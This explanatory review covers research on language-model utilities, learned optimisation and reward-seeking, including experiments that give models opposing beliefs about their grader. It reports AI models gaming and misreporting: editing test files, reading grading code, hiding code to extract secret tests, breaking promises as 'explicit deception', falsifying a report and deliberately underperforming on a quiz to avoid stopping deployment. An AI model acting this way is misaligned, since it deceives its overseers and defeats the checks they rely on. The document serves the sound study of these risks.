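In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did not specify any components in advance. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which outcome each model would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and they presented each pair in both orders.

They fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean $m$ with variance $v$. The probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

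$$F\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should prefer $x$ 84% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model has a similar curve.

The fit uses a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, or 1,000 numbers in all, to describe preferences over 124,750 pairs. With so many more pairs than numbers, the description could easily fail, and it failed less in larger models. For example, no set of fixed utilities could reproduce the choices of a model that prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. If every choice were a coin toss, a quarter of all triples would form cycles like this, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did.

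Weights reappear when Mazeika and colleagues compare quantities. For $N$ units of a good $X$, they fit the curve $a_X \ln N + b_X$ and calculate how much of one good is worth a given amount of another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is better evidence than more forced choices would be, because the model could name anything, but the fitted utilities still leave up to 40% of the answers unexplained.

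### What happens with a neutral option

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. When they added a fifth option for "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. They conclude that the apparent ranking was largely a product of the question format. Unlike the original study, they averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves, but that can't explain the difference between their own two scales.

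The softmax formula can reconcile the results. Suppose GPT-4o chooses Japan over the United States with odds of 3 to 1 when it must pick one, and is 1,000 times as likely to answer "no preference" as "the United States" when that option is offered. Adding the option would leave the odds between the countries at 3 to 1, but the model would answer "no preference" 99.6% of the time. The forced choice may therefore have measured a real tendency. Calling that tendency the value GPT-4o places on a life would still be misleading, because it would almost never affect an answer when the model was free to treat lives equally.

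Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their utilities were stable by translating the questions into six other languages, changing the punctuation, wording and option labels, and placing the questions after long stretches of software code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated throughout. But every version still used a forced choice. Also, any sensible ranking of a list that includes both an asteroid impact and a gift of $10 will put the extremes in the same places, which tends to keep correlations high even if close comparisons change.

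Khan and colleagues found much less stability in models' answers to survey questions about values. They tested five models and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or with words. These changes often shifted answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In a simulated hiring task, asking models to explain themselves before rating cover letters significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. The paper claims only that researchers can't assume stable preferences from one format, not that such preferences never occur.

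### From choices to actions

A fitted utility would matter most if it predicted what a model does when nobody is asking about its preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested this by estimating each model's ranking of outcomes from pairwise choices, then giving the model a task and attaching an outcome to success. Other language models, which did not know which outcome was at stake, judged work done for a highly ranked outcome to be no better than work done for a low-ranked one. In terms of the formula, the outcomes had no detectable weight when the model was writing, although they did have weight when it was choosing between them.

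*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) is more encouraging. Models chose actions with uncertain results, and the preferences inferred from those choices described their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. Part of the contrast may arise because the inferred preferences came from decisions that resembled the behaviour they were meant to describe.

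Language models also estimate other people's preferences, and a single utility function does not seem to describe those estimates. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the answers were consistent, someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $10. The researchers measured how far the answers were from the best-fitting consistent set and concluded that no single utility function could summarise the answers faithfully. This does not show that a model's own choices are inconsistent, because the judgements were about a person's preferences, but a developer who builds an assistant on such estimates would have to deal with the same inconsistency.

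## Does the network itself optimise? The arguments

A fitted utility can summarise a model's choices without showing how the network makes them, and the claim that the network itself optimises is about how it makes them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser in this sense, because only its designer did any searching.

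Reward training always involves one optimiser, the training algorithm, which searches through settings of the network's parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call this the base optimiser. If the trained network also searches, they call it a mesa-optimiser, and its objective can differ from the one used in training.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the objective a network actually uses from its behavioural objective, which is the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its outputs. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, though it may be only to behave as a bottle cap does. A language model's implicit reward is a behavioural objective.

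Model A from the coding example could work by habit or by search. If it works by habit, a request to process a list activates patterns that raise the probability of the word "for", and each new line activates patterns that supply the next. If it works by search, the network forms rough versions of all three programs and compares them.

The two networks might behave differently if the prompt described an unfamiliar test that loops would fail. The searching network could switch to recursion immediately, while the other would switch only if the prompt happened to trigger a suitable habit. But a network with enough habits could also make the switch, which is why the definition refers to internal structure.

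The boundary between optimisers and other systems is also vague. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimiser" exists, and they are unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent pursuit of a goal. The boundary is even harder to draw for language models that reason in writing. A model might write three programs, run the tests on each and submit one that passes. This procedure is a search for passing code, even if the network does no internal search when it carries out each step.

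### From reward to search

The argument for expecting reward training to produce an explicit optimiser has four premises: training selects for reward, search gets more reward than fixed habits when tasks vary, gradient descent can find networks that search, and the objective of that search will be reward or something close to it.

Training tends to select for reward, but the result also depends on what the network already does. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a blog post from an AI safety research group, compares an honest solution that works on 80% of tasks with a cheat that always works. Suppose a network tries the honest solution 20% of the time and the cheat 2% of the time, and otherwise fails. Its average reward is 0.18. Each behaviour has a score that determines how often the network tries it. Under ordinary gradient ascent, the honest solution's score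 rises at a rate of 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.18) = 0.124 and the cheat's at only 0.02 × (1 − 0.18) = 0.016, so the less rewarding behaviour grows faster. Once honest attempts dominate, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the cheat starts to catch up. In this idealised model the cheat eventually becomes dominant, but a real training run may end long before then.

For the advantage of search over habits, Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple calculation. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Training supplies $P$ bits in total and has to cover $N$ kinds of task, each needing a completely different policy. Building a search that contributes $x$ bits whenever the network runs costs $f(x)$ of the training bits. Each kind of task then receives

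$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose training supplies 1,000 bits, and a search worth 10 bits costs 300 to build.

| Kinds of task | Bits per task, habits only | Bits per task, habits and search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 80 |
| 30 | 33 | 33 |
| 100 | 10 | 17 |

Search becomes worthwhile once there are more than 30 kinds of task, because the network can apply all of it to whichever task comes up. It can also be more compact. For example, listing every turn through one long maze may take more space than describing a method that solves any maze.

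The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that every kind of task needs its own policy. Checking for an empty list is a good habit in thousands of programming tasks, so a hundred kinds of task may need only a few policies. Hubinger and colleagues also thought that training would usually favour habits over optimisation within the network in the systems of 2019, whose developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it. Pressure for quick answers favours habits too, because they are worked out in advance.

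Gradient descent may not find search even if search would get more reward. It changes the parameters in small steps, and most of those steps have to improve the reward. A routine for generating candidates may not increase the reward until the network can also compare them. But language models can store intermediate results in their own text, and Hubinger and colleagues expect any such memory to make learned search more likely. They also suggest that predicting what people do may require a process similar to human judgement, including motives. If so, pretraining on human text could already have built some of the parts needed for search.

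The premise about the objective has a different problem, which is that reward training could produce an explicit optimiser whose objective is neither the reward nor what its developers wanted. Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes where every door is red and is rewarded for reaching a door. It could learn to search for doors or for red things. Both objectives earn full reward until the agent enters a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

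### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Turner develops this last objection in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. A coding model of this kind would prefer a broken program recorded as passing its tests to a working program recorded as failing them. Such an agent need not run any search. Conversely, a chess program that searches for winning moves but would ignore a button that raised its score is an explicit optimiser but not a reward optimiser.

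His argument starts from what a reward does during training. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press changes the network so that similar actions become more likely in similar situations. The network was probably computing something about rubbish and bins at the time, so the update strengthens those computations and doesn't add any about the button. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because training has never strengthened a decision made in order to get the button pressed.

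Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. He also asks why we should expect a robot's early thoughts to be about reward rather than, say, the blue walls of the room where it is trained, since both kinds of thought would accompany putting the rubbish away.

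Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learning algorithm will reach the behaviour with the highest reward, but Turner thinks their conditions fail in practice. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an algorithm that calculated the value of every possible state would send the agent to get it. But a real agent leaves most actions untried, and one that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

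He adds that an intelligent agent that already wants rubbish put away would avoid the button, because pressing it would retrain the agent to want button presses, and less rubbish would end up in the bin. This last argument works only if the agent comes to want tidiness before it understands its own training.

Turner still expected intelligent agents to care about reward somewhat, as many people care about pleasure. He limited the essay to algorithms such as PPO that adjust behaviour directly, and said he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model.

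That case led Turner to withdraw his argument that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent thought about reward early in training, when it would not yet know what reward was. A language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and exams before reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons about what the grader will score highly, and the resulting answers score well, the updates can strengthen that reasoning. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may also have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems seek reward.

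Turner still defends the main conclusion, despite evidence that language models often cheat on tests. People call this "reward hacking", but the term covers two behaviours. One is gaming the specification, as when a model hard-codes the expected outputs of unit tests. A model may do this from habit if hard-coding earned reward in training. The other is trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, as when a model overwrites the reward function to return the largest possible number. Turner argued only against this second behaviour. He maintains that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser, a claim that experiments could refute.

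A model's written reasoning may not show its motive either. A model that writes "To get a higher reward, I should do this" could be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating text about AI, seeking reward as a means to some further goal, or stating its actual goal.

### The reply that reward is the target

Some critics on LessWrong reject Turner's conclusion for language models. One says that reward is what people and language models optimise, and that this explains the cheating. The main argument is that a training algorithm with no planning built into it can still produce a network that plans, much as evolution produced people who can plan.

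The critic's example is a choice between two levers, only one of which pays. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If the payout moves to the right lever after training, the network keeps pulling the left one. A second network, trained by the same algorithm, has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. When the payout moves, it pulls the left lever a few more times, gets nothing, and switches to the right without any change to its parameters.

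The second network could be estimating which lever pays more often. Suppose the better lever pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the network starts out 99% sure that the left lever is still the better one. Each failure on the left lever multiplies the odds of a change by four. After three failures in a row, the odds of a change are 64 to 99, and after four they are 256 to 99. A statistician would therefore switch after the fourth failure, but a fixed rule of switching after four failures in a row would do the same without estimating anything. The critic points out that such a rule could replace the calculation, which takes more computation.

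The example shows that algorithms like PPO can produce agents that respond to reward. Its relevance to a language model depends on what the model can observe. A coding agent that runs tests and rewrites its program after each failure resembles the network with a memory, but test results also show whether the code works. An agent trying only to write correct code would use them in the same way. The cheating is a weak argument for the critic's view, since Turner's account also allows for it.

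### Equal scores from different motives

In 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which treats training as a competition between patterns of thought inside the network. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes during training lead the algorithm to strengthen it. How much influence it ends up with depends on those actions, and in this model very different motives can cause the same actions.

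| Motive | Why it produces high-scoring code in training | What it may do after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | It aims at the score | Look for whatever seems to be graded |
| Scheming | A good score helps it keep influence for a later goal | Pursue that goal when it can |
| A mixture of habits | Each habit has earned reward before | Carry on with the habits, whether or not they help |

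If cheating scores best, all three will cheat. Reward-seeking and scheming are more worrying in a capable system, because they can lead to strategies that never occurred in training. The model leaves out some ways motives might form, such as an AI system revising its aims by thinking about them or picking up new ones from other AI systems.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) presents a small case in which researchers can watch this competition. The team wrote 1,500 transcripts in which two characters, Alice and Bob, responded to the same 375 multiple-choice questions, each labelled A or B. Alice answered A-questions correctly and refused B-questions, while Bob did the opposite. After supervised fine-tuning on the transcripts, the small model Gemma 3 1B responded as each character about half the time.

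The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A-questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of name. The model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A-questions and fell from 40% to zero on B-questions. The questions were identical apart from their labels, so the network had not lost the knowledge. Training on B-questions instead made the model answer as Bob and ruined its performance on A-questions.

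Barzdukas and colleagues made the characters artificially distinct, and a character's name is not a motive. But their experiment shows that reward can change which existing policy a model follows, with bad effects on its answers to questions outside training. Adding newer tasks may not fix this. In another of their set-ups, a model trained on tasks marked 2025 did poorly on those marked 2026 and 2027, and further training on the 2026 tasks did not help with the 2027 ones. Højmark and colleagues also point out that a wider range of training tasks may not expose a competent reward-seeker.

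When two patterns earn equal reward, ordinary gradient ascent enlarges the lead of whichever was more common at the start, as with the loop and recursive programs. Barzdukas and colleagues prove this for such mixtures. Geodesic applies it to motives. Suppose 80% of a network's attempts at a task fail, 15% come from wanting to help the user, and 5% come from wanting to please the grader. Suppose also that attempts from either motive always succeed and that the algorithm adjusts one score for each pattern. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, about 96.5% of attempts come from wanting to help and 2.5% from wanting to please the grader. Swapping the starting shares of the two motives swaps their final shares, but the success rate is the same in both runs throughout training.

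A perfectly enforced KL penalty would prevent this drift if it applied to the patterns themselves. With such a penalty and a failure rate of 1%, the shares would be about 74% and 25%, still three to one, so the starting mixture would determine which motive was more common.

### When reward-seeking might win

The forum post *Physics of RL* sets out a mathematical model of when reward-seeking should beat task-specific habits. On each task, the model reasons about the grader with probability $p$ and otherwise relies on habits. Its expected reward is

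$$p\, s_R + (1 - p)\, s_H$$

where $s_R$ is its average reward when it reasons about the grader and $s_H$ is its average reward when it does not. Training raises $p$ when $s_R$ is larger, but it also improves both skills, and each improves faster the more the model uses it. (The symbols here are simplified.)

Suppose reasoning about the grader scores 0.6 and habits score 0.3, but the model reasons about the grader only 1% of the time. On a single task, the habits get 99% of the practice and may catch up before the reasoning becomes common. Here, both can reach a perfect score, and once they score equally, training no longer favours either. Reasoning about the grader can also become dominant even if the two start out equal, provided it improves much faster.

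Training on many different tasks can change the outcome. The habit of working out what the grader will reward might carry over from one task to another, while a trick for sorting lists may be useless for writing sonnets. If each other task contributes a tenth as much to the growth of reward-seeking as the task itself, training on 101 tasks makes reward-seeking grow 11 times as fast, while habits that don't transfer grow no faster than before. In simulations based on such assumptions, reward-seeking could start out rarer than those habits and still overtake them if there were enough different tasks. The number of tasks needed was close to a straight-line function of reward-seeking's starting probability when both were plotted on logarithmic scales.

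On this argument, varied training could favour a general strategy of working out what scores well, even though it should also make it harder for a model to get by on narrow tricks. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that reward-seeking transfers at least as well as other skills. Arithmetic also transfers well, and a general habit of doing what the user asked might too. One commenter would also count the effort of reasoning about the grader against reward-seeking, since a model that still has to learn each task might do better to put that effort into the task. *Physics of RL* warns against taking the details seriously and proposes experiments on language models to measure the quantities it assumes.

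### Simulators and characters

The arguments above mostly assume that a goal, if there is one, belongs to the network. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus suggested instead thinking of a model trained to predict text as a simulator. The laws of physics have no goals, though they govern people who do. Similarly, a network could write as a scheming politician or a careful nurse without sharing the aims of either.

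The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and his colleagues made a similar case in 2023, describing chatbots as playing roles. In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot may claim to have thought of an object and answer questions about it. If the user regenerates the response that reveals the object, the chatbot can name a different one each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. The network had not chosen an object, although the character it was playing claimed to have done so.

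A goal could work like the object. A prompt about an exam might lead the network to play a student who wants high marks, and the network would represent and use that objective only while playing the student. Reward training then changes the mixture of characters. On the Bayesian reading of the exponential tilt, high reward is evidence about which character is writing. In the earlier example, the intentions to help the user and to please the grader would belong to two characters whose work looks equally good.

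The simulator view explains why a prompt can change a model's apparent values so easily. It offers limited reassurance, because a network that always plays a reward-seeking character will act much like a reward-seeker. It also doesn't rule out explicit optimisation, since playing a good chess player convincingly may require some way of finding good moves. And janus was writing about models trained only to predict text, whereas long reinforcement learning on tasks could build skills and aims that don't correspond to any character in that text.

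### Looking for plans inside networks

Chess provides some of the clearest evidence that a network can look ahead. Hubinger and colleagues thought a plain network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, in which a program explores possible moves, replies and further moves, to play chess well. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, normally combines its network with a separate tree search, but the network also plays well alone.

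*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) summarises a 2024 study of the network by Jenner and colleagues. On puzzles that the network solved, its internal activity contained information about its own second move. The network was using this information, because when the researchers replaced the activity for that move's target square with activity from a slightly different position, it became much less likely to choose the correct first move.

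Sandmann and colleagues then read off the move the network would have chosen at each of its 15 layers. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. Most of the solutions were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Its look-ahead also worked in these positions. When the researchers steered the network away from its preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

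The network has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97% of these failures, this estimate was more favourable after the correct move than after the move the network chose. An explicit optimiser would have compared the two estimates and played the move with the better one. Here look-ahead was one influence on the choice, and a learned preference for safe moves could override it. The network had learned to choose moves by imitating the results of the separate search, so the case also does not show what direct training on reward would produce. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) provides similar evidence outside chess by describing how a recurrent network plans in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

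In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a language model as planning only if it represents a later word in a way that causes it to write that word, and the same representation also shapes the words leading up to it. Their simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the network must already represent the word that follows.

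Among the Qwen3 models whose internals were examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. The smallest always chose "a". Switching off the internal features for the planned word, which was one word ahead, made "an" less likely, and amplifying those features in models that had failed made "an" more likely.

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025), earlier researchers had found that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. This is fairly close to the definition of search, because the model held two candidates and built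 a line towards one of them, but the experiment does not show how it chose between them.

Nainani and colleagues gave the same line to the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. The model also found a rhyme, "habit", but the features for that word had no effect until the last moment, so it had improvised the rhyme rather than planned it. On programming problems it only sometimes planned. When it was sorting pairs by their second element, for example, a feature for the "1" that indexes that element was already active when the model wrote a comma several tokens earlier. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the resulting code failed its tests. The version of Gemma without instruction training also planned, though less effectively, which suggests that later training refined an ability that pretraining had produced.

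Researchers disagree about how widespread such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom used it to shape the rest of the line.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show that the answer can depend on the test. They trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a network's activity at the line break, and the predictions improved with model size in all three families they studied. Then they replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, which kept using the last word of the first line instead of the rhyme information present at the line break. Such a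 model could still plan a rhyme from that earlier word, so the result limits where a plan might be more than whether one exists.

All of these language models are far behind the strongest systems of 2026, which may plan more if planning grows with scale. But finding more planning would not show what objective it serves. The experiments identified a planned word or token, and a plan to write "rabbit" contains nothing about a grader. To show that a coding model searches for reward, researchers would have to find an internal estimate of how the grader will score each candidate program, then change that estimate without changing the model's representation of which programs work. If the model then submitted a program it still represented as broken, the predicted score would be guiding its choice. If its choice changed only when researchers altered its representation of which programs work, it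 would be an optimiser whose objective is working code.

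## Do models act on what they think is rewarded? The tests

A coding model that tries to do what its developers want and one that tries to get the grader's approval write the same code wherever the grader is right. We couldn't tell them apart by watching them work on those tasks or by training them further on them.

A case that the grader gets wrong would distinguish them, as the knuckle question distinguished a weight on truth from a weight on the grader's belief. But a capable model may recognise such a case as a test. Højmark and colleagues wrote prompts stating a grader preference that conflicted with what users or developers wanted. In one run, the model decided that the stated preference was a trap and sided with the developers. In another, it appeared loyal to users, but it chose what they wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice.

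Written reasoning is not a reliable guide either. A model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, and when it does mention the grader, its final action often doesn't follow clearly from what it wrote. In a July 2026 study, Højmark and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI therefore tested whether a model would act differently if it believed that the grader rewarded something else.

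### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

To give a model a new belief, the researchers fine-tuned it on thousands of invented news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents set in a world where the belief is true. One is a transcript of a company meeting where staff learn that OpenAI's leadership regards double quotation marks in code as a commitment. Another is a training manual for a fictional European law that requires aviation software to use explicit loops. A model would probably doubt these claims or suspect a test if it read them in a prompt, but after fine-tuning it recalls them as background knowledge.

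The documents describe what somebody rewards or prefers, but never how AI models respond. If they had described responses, the fine-tuned model could have imitated them without giving any weight to anybody's approval.

Early attempts used one authority at a time and failed. The researchers had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, to please OpenAI's leadership. They then taught it that European law favoured list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model reasoned that the leadership must support European law, and wrote comprehensions. A similar inference would spoil a test of reward-seeking, because a model that only tries to help users might do what the grader rewards on the assumption that users like it too.

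The researchers solved this by putting two authorities in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ rewards a feature $f$, such as comprehensions, while another authority $D$ prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies in the log-odds of $f$:

$$\Delta = \text{logit}\, R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\, R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

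$R$ is the share of a copy's outputs that have the feature, and the logit turns a share into log-odds. (The researchers add one imaginary output with the feature and one without, so that a share of 0% or 100% doesn't give an infinite result.)

The weighted-reward formula gives this number a simple interpretation. Let each authority's approval be a reward component that is 1 if an output follows that authority's preference and 0 if it doesn't. For the first copy, the log-odds of $f$ are then $b + (w_G - w_D)/\beta$, where $b$ covers everything else that affects the choice. For the second copy, they are $b - (w_G - w_D)/\beta$. Subtracting gives

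$$\Delta = \frac{2(w_G - w_D)}{\beta}$$

A positive gap therefore means that the grader's approval has more weight than the other authority's, and a negative gap means it has less. Ordinary habits are part of $b$, so they cancel. This interpretation assumes that fine-tuning changed only the two beliefs and that the copies recall both when they choose.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, then tried to infer from each version's behaviour whom it had learned to please. On short Python problems, the method gave the right answer for all three. One copy of the grader-pleasing version was told that the grader wanted comprehensions and users didn't, and another was told the reverse. The rates at which the two copies used comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing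 version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and note that the original model already favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but they offered it after the fact, for the only version the method got wrong.

### Promises by early and late checkpoints

The main experiment used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They came from the reinforcement learning run that built up the capabilities of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. None had been through safety training.

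In one test, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, then gets a coding task it can't complete without that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. Each figure comes from about 300 runs.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
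|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Changing the belief multiplied the model's odds of breaking its promise by 2.1 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one. Under the formula above, this means that the grader's weight minus the leadership's, divided by beta, rose from about 0.37 to 2.1.

For the early checkpoint, both rates were well below the rate before fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so many documents about honesty made the model more honest regardless of what it believed about the grader. A shift that affects both copies equally doesn't change the gap between them, but it does mean that neither 40% nor 24% describes the original checkpoint. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its original rate, so almost all of its change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The late checkpoint may have already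 assumed that reward came from completing the task.

In one transcript, which the researchers chose because it is striking, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considers admitting that it can't do the task, but concludes that the unit tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down. It decides to make the promise and break it, and calls this "explicit deception" in its reasoning.

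In a second test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The two beliefs again led to similar behaviour at the early checkpoint and very different behaviour at the late one.

### Coding style across the run

The honesty tests extended an earlier part of the study, which measured three features of code: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors gracefully or stops at once. The researchers chose these features because neither option is the correct one, the choice comes up in many kinds of coding task, and it is quick to measure. They compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. Testing six pairs of authorities on three features in two directions took 36 fine-tuned models for each of four checkpoints.

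Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The gap clearly grew on the short Python problems and the promise task. Results were mixed on a set of ordinary programming exercises and a set that combined code with ethical dilemmas, and Højmark and colleagues do not know why.

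The researchers checked separately whether later checkpoints remembered the documents better, and whether longer reasoning gave them more chances to recall the documents. Neither accounted for the change. The flat gaps between the other authorities do not rule out better memory by themselves. If a model gives users and the leadership equal weight, the gap between them is zero however well it remembers their preferences, whereas better memory would enlarge an existing gap in the grader's favour.

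The evidence covers one training run of one model, mostly on short tasks. OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it, so 87% is not an estimate of how often the released model would have broken its promise. The method also needed a lot of adjustment to give reliable results, and a gap of zero on a new model could mean that the documents didn't work.

The gap also doesn't show why the grader's approval matters to the model. The model might value approval for its own sake, which researchers call terminal reward-seeking, or only as a means to some other goal, which they call instrumental reward-seeking. A scheming model would be the instrumental kind. Both kinds would change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader changed. The instrumental kind is more dangerous because it would have no reason to please a grader that could no longer affect it.

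### Models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied a further test. It had used reinforcement learning on coding tasks to train versions of gpt-oss-120b and the open model Kimi K2.5, and both had learned to pass the unit tests by editing the files that contained them. A model could do this from a narrow habit, without any beliefs about graders. If so, documents about quotation marks and loops should affect it no more than they affected the original model.

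| | Original model | Model trained to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The table shows how much the rate of comprehensions shifted towards the grader's preference on short Python problems, averaged over the three opposing authorities. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the increase suggests that gpt-oss-120b had learned something more general than one trick. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that this model had adopted cheating less strongly. The change may also have been smaller because the documents were all about OpenAI's grader, which a model from another company might not treat as its own.

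These two models show only that, in gpt-oss-120b at least, learning to cheat and learning to follow the grader's preferences went together. This is compatible with the earlier point that specification gaming can come from habit.

### The odd-number test

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a much simpler test. A user asks for a random odd number, but the prompt also contains what looks like a stray block of data, which reveals a grader that rewards even numbers. A late o3 checkpoint works out that it should return an even number and answers 4.

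A single answer like this might only show that the model treats any conspicuous hint as an instruction. Variations on the test make that less likely to be the full explanation. The effect persisted when the researchers renamed the reward field. When they wrote the hint in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, the late checkpoint decoded it in its reasoning and still followed it. It sometimes followed the hint even when told clearly that nobody wanted it to. It also sometimes followed the hint when the prompt warned that people would read its reasoning if it did, in some cases after concluding that the warning was a bluff.

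Across different wordings of the request, the late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. This agrees with the results from the documents, but the test has a weakness the documents were meant to avoid, because the model can see the conflict. Its reasoning goes back and forth over what the prompt is really for, so a reader can find support in it for almost any account of the model's motive.

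Models also look for graders that nobody has shown them. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of runs. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the secret tests. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had evaluated with the same software.

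### How often models reason about graders

In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of metagaming, its term for reasoning about how somebody scores or monitors a task when the scoring or monitoring is not part of the task's scenario. Metagaming is broader than reward-seeking, since a model can think about a grader and then ignore it. It became more common during o3's capabilities training, both in tests of capability and in tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

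In the test with the falsified report, the model reasoned more about oversight while the total length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so it was not simply writing more about everything. In another test, the model learned that a high score on a quiz would stop its deployment, and it reasoned more about being evaluated as training went on. This increase did not appear when a low score would stop deployment instead, though the two versions were otherwise alike.

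More reasoning about graders did not always change what the model did. In one test, the model had to answer a survey about its own wish for power twice, once in private and once for a safety board. The late checkpoint considered many more ideas about what might earn reward than the early one did, but it misled the board about as often.

Safety training had very different effects from one test to another. The table compares the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released.

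| Test | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Quiz where a high score stops deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying a report | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

OpenAI can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the last row means the model stopped reasoning about graders or only stopped writing such thoughts down. Safety training did not remove the tendency in general, since the model deliberately did badly on the quiz more often after safety training than before.

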